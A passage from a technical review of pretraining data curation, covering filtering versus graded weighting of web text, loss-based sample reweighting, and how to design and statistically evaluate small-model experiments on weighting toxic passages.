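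Mohri and colleagues projected from this pattern that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their source would beat RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times the largest pretraining run they cite. A model that made four passes over those tokens would need about 170 trillion parameters. The projection also extends to a corpus 24,000 times larger than any they tested, so it is much less certain than the small-scale results.

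At ordinary computing budgets, better data still saves a great deal of computing. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, the improvement in datasets was equivalent to using 12 times as much computing power, while the improvement in model designs was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. The newer datasets were built from broader collections of web pages as well as with better filters, so filtering accounts for only part of the gain.

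A better filter can also discard less text. Liang (2026), in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, used a language model with written instructions to turn raw web pages into clean text or reject them. This produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's filters did from the same pages, and models with up to 2.9 billion parameters predicted test text better after training on the result. Some of the improvement may come from cleaning the pages rather than choosing them differently.

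### Why junk can be harmless

Mohri and colleagues also added junk to their unfiltered sample. Pages of random letters did little harm to large models. Pages with their words shuffled eventually helped a model with 330 million parameters, except at the largest quantity, which was eight times the original sample. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" near "Paris", so a model can learn something from it.

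The cancellation of weights helps explain why junk does so little damage. After a few shuffled words, a model can distinguish junk from normal pages, so what it learns from junk needn't affect its predictions on normal pages. It can't do this at the start of a page. Adding shuffled text twice the size of the original sample improved average predictions but not predictions of a page's first token.

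This separation also takes capacity, because the model has to learn about both kinds of page. Mohri and colleagues prove a simple version of this claim for a linear model that learns several unrelated tasks. If the model is large enough, the tasks don't interfere, but a smaller model loses accuracy on some of them.

Text that resembles good text but continues differently is more dangerous. A model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn the error. The researchers used a language model to look for such errors in web pages related to exam questions in four subjects. Pages that supported the right answer were more than ten times as common as pages that contradicted it.

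Toxic text can also follow an ordinary opening, so it can change what a model writes in ordinary contexts. Mohri and colleagues measured loss and benchmark scores, not toxic output, so their results don't show that a toxicity filter is unnecessary.

### Fitting the sampling rates

QuRating's formula assumes that the same temperature suits every subject. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin, an open project for training language models, instead estimates the best rates from experiments. The project started with 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens, removed duplicates and deleted documents that overlapped with benchmark questions. Software then sorted the rest into 200 groups, one for each combination of 40 topics and five quality bands, with separate quality thresholds for prose, code and mathematics.

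The team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of these groups. They fitted a regression that predicts benchmark scores from the 200 sampling rates, then used it to guide the mixture for a large model. This approach can give poor code a different rate from poor prose, and it can set a group's rate to zero, so a cutoff is one possible result.

Fitting 200 rates from about 1,000 runs leaves only five runs per rate, which gives little information about how groups interact. The regression also scores text only by its effect on the chosen benchmarks. If none of them measures toxicity, any hateful essay that falls into a useful group will get a high rate.

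### Weights from the model's own loss

Marin's method fixes the rates before the main training run. Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining*, instead let the weights change as the model learns. At each step, they rescale the losses ℓ of the texts in a batch to run from −1 to 1, convert each rescaled loss *h* to a score *s*, and turn the scores into weights:

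$$h_i=\frac{2(\ell_i-\ell_{\min})}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}-1,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{s_i/r}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/r}}$$

The parameter *r* works like a temperature. It starts high, so that all texts count almost equally, and falls during training. Computing the weights takes very little extra computation because training already computes the losses.

Sow and colleagues compared three ways of choosing *s*. The table shows the relative weights for *r* = 1, along with results for a model with about 300 million parameters.

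| Score *s* | Easiest text | Middle | Hardest text | Average loss | Average accuracy on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every text | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.13 | 39.4% |
| min(*h* + 1, 1) | 0.37 | 1 | 1 | 3.10 | 40.9% |
| 1 − *h*² | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 | 3.19 | 39.3% |
| \|*h*\| | 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 3.21 | 39.8% |

Downweighting only the easy texts worked best. It also raised the average score on 19 tasks from 46.6% to 47.6% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 51.1% for one with 7 billion. But the smaller model's loss on computer code, the easiest of the seven sources to predict, rose from 1.66 to 1.72.

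Without a term that keeps the weights from becoming too uneven, the theory would imply dropping the easier half of the data and doubling the weight of the rest. The researchers say this works poorly in practice but give no figures.

A milder cutoff can work. *ESLM* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) uses the first few layers of the model to score each text, skips the 5% to 20% with the lowest scores, then drops the lowest-scoring tokens in the remaining texts from the loss. A 350-million-parameter model trained this way reached the same loss as ordinary training with 22.5% fewer operations. But current processors skip scattered tokens inefficiently, and a 124-million-parameter model took 9.9 to 11.7 hours to reach a target loss with ESLM, compared with 5.3 hours for ordinary training.

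### What a high loss means

A high loss can mean that a text has something to teach or that it is noise. If *p* is the true distribution of the next token and *p*_θ is the model's prediction, the expected loss has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

The first part, the entropy of *p*, measures how unpredictable the text is, and training can't reduce it. The second part is the model's remaining error. Each letter in a random string has a loss of at least ln 26, or about 3.26, however long the model trains. A page of unfamiliar mathematics might start with the same loss, but that loss would fall as the model learned the notation. Giving high-loss text more weight therefore helps the model learn the mathematics but wastes training on the random string.

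Loss is a poor measure of text quality. Low-loss text includes simple, repetitive pages. When Wettig and colleagues selected the text that was easiest for an existing model to predict, the average score was 41.7, and selecting the hardest text gave 43.5. Both scores were worse than with random selection.

Sow and colleagues may have had better results because their training collections already excluded much of the worst noise, and because their method gives the hardest text no more weight than text of medium difficulty. The method also keeps all the text instead of only one extreme.

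Li and colleagues, who raised the weight of mathematics, used loss in the opposite direction from Sow. Their automatic weights are proportional to 1/√ℓ, where ℓ is a source's average loss, so a source with a loss of 1 gets twice the weight of one with a loss of 4. Both methods improved results. They don't directly contradict each other, because Sow's compares texts within a batch and Li's compares whole sources, but together they show that a developer can't tell from a high loss alone whether to raise or lower a weight.

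Several methods try to separate difficulty from noise. Bal and colleagues tested a version that scores each token by how uncertain the model's prediction was before the token appeared. A typing error in a familiar phrase has a high loss but low uncertainty, so this version gives it a low score, though random letters still score highly. An earlier method, Rho-1, compares the model's loss with that of a reference model, since a token that has a high loss under both models is more likely to be noise. In Bal and colleagues' tests, Rho-1 did no better than ordinary training, but the reference models had no better training data than the models they guided.

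*Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* proposes weighting texts by their similarity to trusted examples, and argues that loss weights preserve variety that filtering would discard. This method avoids mistaking noisy text for difficult text, but the developer has to choose examples that represent everything a general-purpose model should learn.

### Choosing between a cutoff and graded weights

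A cutoff is enough for pages from which a model can learn almost nothing, such as random characters and exact duplicates, and removing them saves compute. A cutoff can also suit a narrow goal. In Wettig's experiments, training on only the text with the most educational value gave the best reading comprehension score, 54.7 compared with 53.3 for sampling, but lowered scores on common sense and world knowledge.

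Graded sampling is more useful when the model needs broad knowledge or when good text is running out. When good text is running out, the developer can repeat the best text a few times, use average text once and sample the worst text rarely. Reflection AI's schedule for Beam, which made training more efficient, combined this kind of grading with a cutoff. Mohri and colleagues didn't test weights, so it isn't known whether downweighting the worst web pages would work better than either filtering them out or keeping them at full weight.

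A developer who uses both kinds of weight has to check how they combine. If the quality schedule includes a well-written hateful essay twice and the toxicity policy gives it a weight of 0.2, its total weight is 0.4. To get the intended 0.2, the developer would have to lower the toxicity weight to 0.1 or exempt toxic text from repetition.

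## Testing a weighting policy before the full training run

A developer can't determine from published results whether to give toxic text a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, but experiments on small models can help. The effects are likely to be small, and several common mistakes can produce a spurious difference or hide a real one.

### Six versions of the training data

Suppose a developer trains models with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and a filter flags passages containing 5 billion of those tokens. The runs in the table separate the effect of the weight given to flagged passages from the effect of losing text.

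| Treatment of the flagged passages | Other text, in tokens | Flagged text, in tokens | Effective share of flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 95 billion | 5 billion | 5% |
| Weight 0.3 | 95 billion | 5 billion | 1.55% |
| Weight 0.1 | 95 billion | 5 billion | 0.52% |
| Loss masking | 95 billion | 5 billion | 0%, but visible |
| Removal (weight 0) | 100 billion, including 5 billion new | None | 0% |
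| Control: weight 1, with some harmless text replaced | 95 billion, including 5 billion new | 5 billion | 5% |

The developer removes the 5 billion flagged tokens and replaces them with new harmless text to keep the total constant. In the control run, adapted from the BabyLM experiment, the developer instead removes 5 billion harmless tokens and replaces them with the same new text. If the removed harmless passages come from the same kinds of website as the flagged ones, a difference between the two runs is probably due to toxicity.

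All six versions should set weights by passage rather than by document, so that harmless replies to toxic text keep their full weight. The developer then gives every model the same post-training before measuring refusals.

Training each version five times would take 30 runs. At the price per operation assumed in the protein experiment, each run would cost about $2,000, for a total of about $60,000, not including post-training and testing.

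### What to measure

The developer needs all these measures for every model.

| Measure | Test |
|---|---|
| Recognition | Linear probes on labelled text from sources that the filter's classifier didn't train on |
| Toxic generation | Continuations of neutral and hostile openings, and text written without a prompt |
| Refusals | Shares of harmful and harmless requests that the model declines |
| Reasoning about harm | Choosing the right explanation of why a text is harmful |
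| Minority dialects | Prediction loss, recognition errors and refusals on harmless text in each dialect |

Small models are poor at writing explanations. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* that models early in pretraining often failed to give a valid answer to a multiple-choice question, even after five worked examples. Instead of asking a small model to write an explanation, a developer can compare the probabilities it assigns to a good one ("it blames a whole group for one man's crime") and a bad one ("it contains a swear word").

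The probability a model assigns to the correct answer can also reveal differences that accuracy misses. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) used small models to predict which of two datasets would produce the better large model. On two programming tests, predictions based on accuracy were little better than guessing, while those based on this probability were right about 80% of the time.

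Measuring results for separate groups takes more runs than measuring overall results. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) describes a toxicity classifier fine-tuned several times with different random seeds. Its accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, but a measure of unequal errors between groups ranged from 0.11 to 0.30.

### How precise an AUROC is

Hanley and McNeil published a formula in 1982 for the approximate standard error of an AUROC. If *A* is the AUROC and the test has *n* toxic items and *n* harmless ones, it is

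$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A}-A^2\right)+(n-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-A^2\right)}{n^2}}$$

For an AUROC of 0.80 and 1,000 items of each kind, this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16+26.6+71.0}{1{,}000{,}000}}\approx 0.0099$$

If two models were scored on separate tests of this size, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √2 times that of a single score, or 0.014. The scores of two equally good models would differ by 0.01 or more nearly half the time.

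Giving both models the same items makes the comparison more precise, because a comment that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such paired comparisons for average scores, and the same reasoning applies to AUROC. If the two estimates have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the gap is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gap}}=\mathrm{SE}\,\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

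With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls from 0.014 to 0.0063, so a gap of 0.01 is 1.6 standard errors, which is still inconclusive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.01, the developer would need about 15,300 items of each kind with separate tests, or 3,100 with a paired test.

### When one run looks like an effect

A larger test doesn't reduce the variation between training runs with different seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, mainly the starting parameters and the order of the text. Yahia and colleagues compared ten seeds of a 410-million-parameter model on CrowS-Pairs, a test of whether models prefer stereotypes. The overall score had a standard deviation of 1.21 points, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points.

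They also report that keeping only the top tenth of documents by quality raised the overall score by 3.70 points on one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 on another. They conclude that the effect of filtering depends on the corpus, but they compared single runs. If those models vary as much between seeds as the smaller ones did, the gap between two runs of the same recipe has a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so the 1.85-point drop could easily be due to chance.

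Even the direction of an effect can depend on the random seed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a change to early training moved the score on a grammar test by between −0.3 and +0.9 points across seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that in fine-tuning, variation between seeds was about twice the error from the limited number of test questions.

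Estimates of how much the random seed affects pretraining differ. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark scores across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, close to the size proposed here. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports that training was largely stable across ten seeds at each of five model sizes, with some exceptions.

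If σ is the standard deviation between runs and the developer trains *k* models with each weight, the standard error of the gap between the averages is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{k}+\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gap}}^2}$$

The table assumes a σ of 0.01 for AUROC and a paired test with a correlation of 0.8.

| Seeds for each weight | 1,000 items of each kind | 10,000 items of each kind |
|---|---|---|
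| 1 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.005 |

With one seed, using ten times as many test items hardly reduces the standard error. A gap of 0.01 is about twice its standard error only with ten seeds and the larger test. A developer limited to five seeds and the smaller test can expect to detect only gaps of about 0.02 or more.

Using the same seeds for every weight can also make comparisons between weights less noisy. In the *Synthetic Pre-pretraining* experiment, the baseline's average benchmark score varied by 0.5 points across three seeds, but the improvement over the baseline varied by only 0.2 points.

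In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) present a method that accounts for variation across both seeds and test items. Their software repeatedly draws both at random, with replacement, and recalculates the gap each time. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the gap is. Their proof covers averages such as accuracy, but they expect the method to work for AUROC too.

*ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web text, using five seeds for each. The worst model from one method scored higher than the best model from the other, which is convincing evidence of a difference between the methods. When several full runs are too expensive, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating noise from the spread of scores among the last few saved versions of a single model.

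Making many comparisons also produces false alarms. Six versions of the data form 15 pairs, and comparing each pair on eight scores makes 120 comparisons. Even if the treatments had no effect, about six would be significant at the usual 5% level. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) covers tests of several models at once. The developer should also choose the main comparison in advance, such as recognition at weight 0.1 against recognition after removal.

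### Faults in the toxicity scores

Using the filter's classifier to evaluate the models makes filtering look more effective than it is. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 texts from the unfiltered model are toxic, 60 obviously and 40 in veiled terms, and the classifier detects only the obvious ones. If filtering cuts the obvious ones to 6 and leaves the 40 veiled ones, measured toxicity falls by 90%, but actual toxicity falls by only 54%.

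The blind spots in a filter's classifier can be large. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Switching to Detoxify may not help, because it was trained on competition data from Jigsaw, which also developed Perspective. To check for blind spots, people should label a sample of texts from every model without knowing which model produced them, then see whether the classifier shows a much larger fall in objectionable text than their labels do.

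Scoring services also change. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the existing output of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that was then about six months old. The share of output that Perspective labelled toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place.

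Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the scores for those texts change, the scoring service has changed, and all the earlier output and the prompts need rescoring. The prompts are included because combining their old labels with new scores for continuations made models look less toxic than scoring everything together. With Perspective closing, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels or open classifiers with fixed versions. They have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts as a historical reference.

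### Differences that fine-tuning hides

Two models can look the same after supervised fine-tuning and still respond differently to later training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of a partly pretrained model with one billion parameters on 500 million more tokens. They used ordinary web text for one copy and, for another, safety text that included harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques.

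After identical fine-tuning, the web-text and safety-text copies differed by only about one point in refusals, instruction following and general ability. Identical DPO training for helpfulness then lowered refusals of harmful requests by 32.2 points in the web-text copy and 24.0 points in the safety-text copy. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic lowered them by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and 6.1 points in the safety-text copy.

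The safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse. A separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were.

A developer should therefore test each model after pretraining, after fine-tuning and again after preference training. Flagged passages should also occupy the same positions in every version that contains them, because position affects the results. The safety text gave little protection when other text followed it, and had almost no effect when the model had already trained on 4 trillion tokens.

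### From small models to large ones

Small models can usually show which of two datasets will produce the better large model. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes on 25 datasets. Rankings from the 150-million-parameter models correctly identified the better of two datasets for a one-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time, and extrapolating from several sizes did no better. Those datasets often differed a great deal, so it will probably be harder to rank two policies that differ only in whether they give 5% of the text a weight of 0.1 or 0.3.

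*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) also supports the use of small models. It reports that they could choose useful training data for a 760-million-parameter model, and that making them smaller did not reduce the benefit until they used only about a quarter of the larger model's computing power.

The learning rate used in small training runs can change how datasets rank. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that slightly raising the learning rate of a 125-million-parameter model reversed which of two versions of a web dataset was better. They also found that across 23 datasets, very low learning rates raised the rank correlation between small models and carefully tuned larger ones from below 0.75 to above 0.92, and they suggest rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual. But models trained this way may be too weak for tests of refusal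 or toxic generation, so a developer could instead check that the ranking holds at two ordinary learning rates.

Another risk of low weights is that a small model may learn nothing from a source that a larger model would learn well. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, models with 70 million parameters memorized almost none of the invented biographies when these made up 25% or less of the training text. At 20%, they still failed after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

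A small model might show no difference between a weight of 0.1 and removal even when a large model would. Proxy runs like Marin's have the same problem. The ability to recognize toxicity may not depend on a sharp threshold in model size, but testing three sizes would help reveal one. If the gap between a weight of 0.1 and removal widens with size, the smallest models are a poor guide to the full run.

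### Reading a mixed result

The results below are invented for this experiment. In this example, differences of less than 0.02 in AUROC, or less than two percentage points in the other rows, could be due to chance.

| Measure | Removal | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 | Loss masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition (AUROC) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Toxic continuations before post-training | 4% | 5% | 9% | 5% |
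| Toxic continuations after post-training | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Harmful requests refused | 88% | 88% | 92% | 91% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6% | 7% | 10% | 6% |

A weight of 0.1 has no detectable effect compared with removal. A weight of 0.3 improves recognition but more than doubles toxic continuations before post-training. Post-training removes most of that increase, so the increase matters mainly if the developer releases the pretrained model or users can undo the post-training. To check the second risk, the developer can train each finished model on harmless data, such as math problems, and measure toxicity and refusals again.

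The model with weight 0.3 also refuses both harmful and harmless requests more often, by four percentage points each, so its better recognition hasn't clearly made it better at distinguishing which requests to refuse. Loss masking gives nearly the same recognition with no detectable increase in toxic output or in refusals of harmless requests, so it is the best choice here.

If the classifier couldn't locate toxic passages well enough for masking, the developer would have to balance the model's ability to recognize toxic text against its tendency to generate it. The developer could use the weight of 0.3 for a forum's moderation model, which only labels posts. For a public assistant, the developer could set limits on toxic output and over-refusal before seeing the results, then choose the treatment with the best recognition among those that meet both limits.
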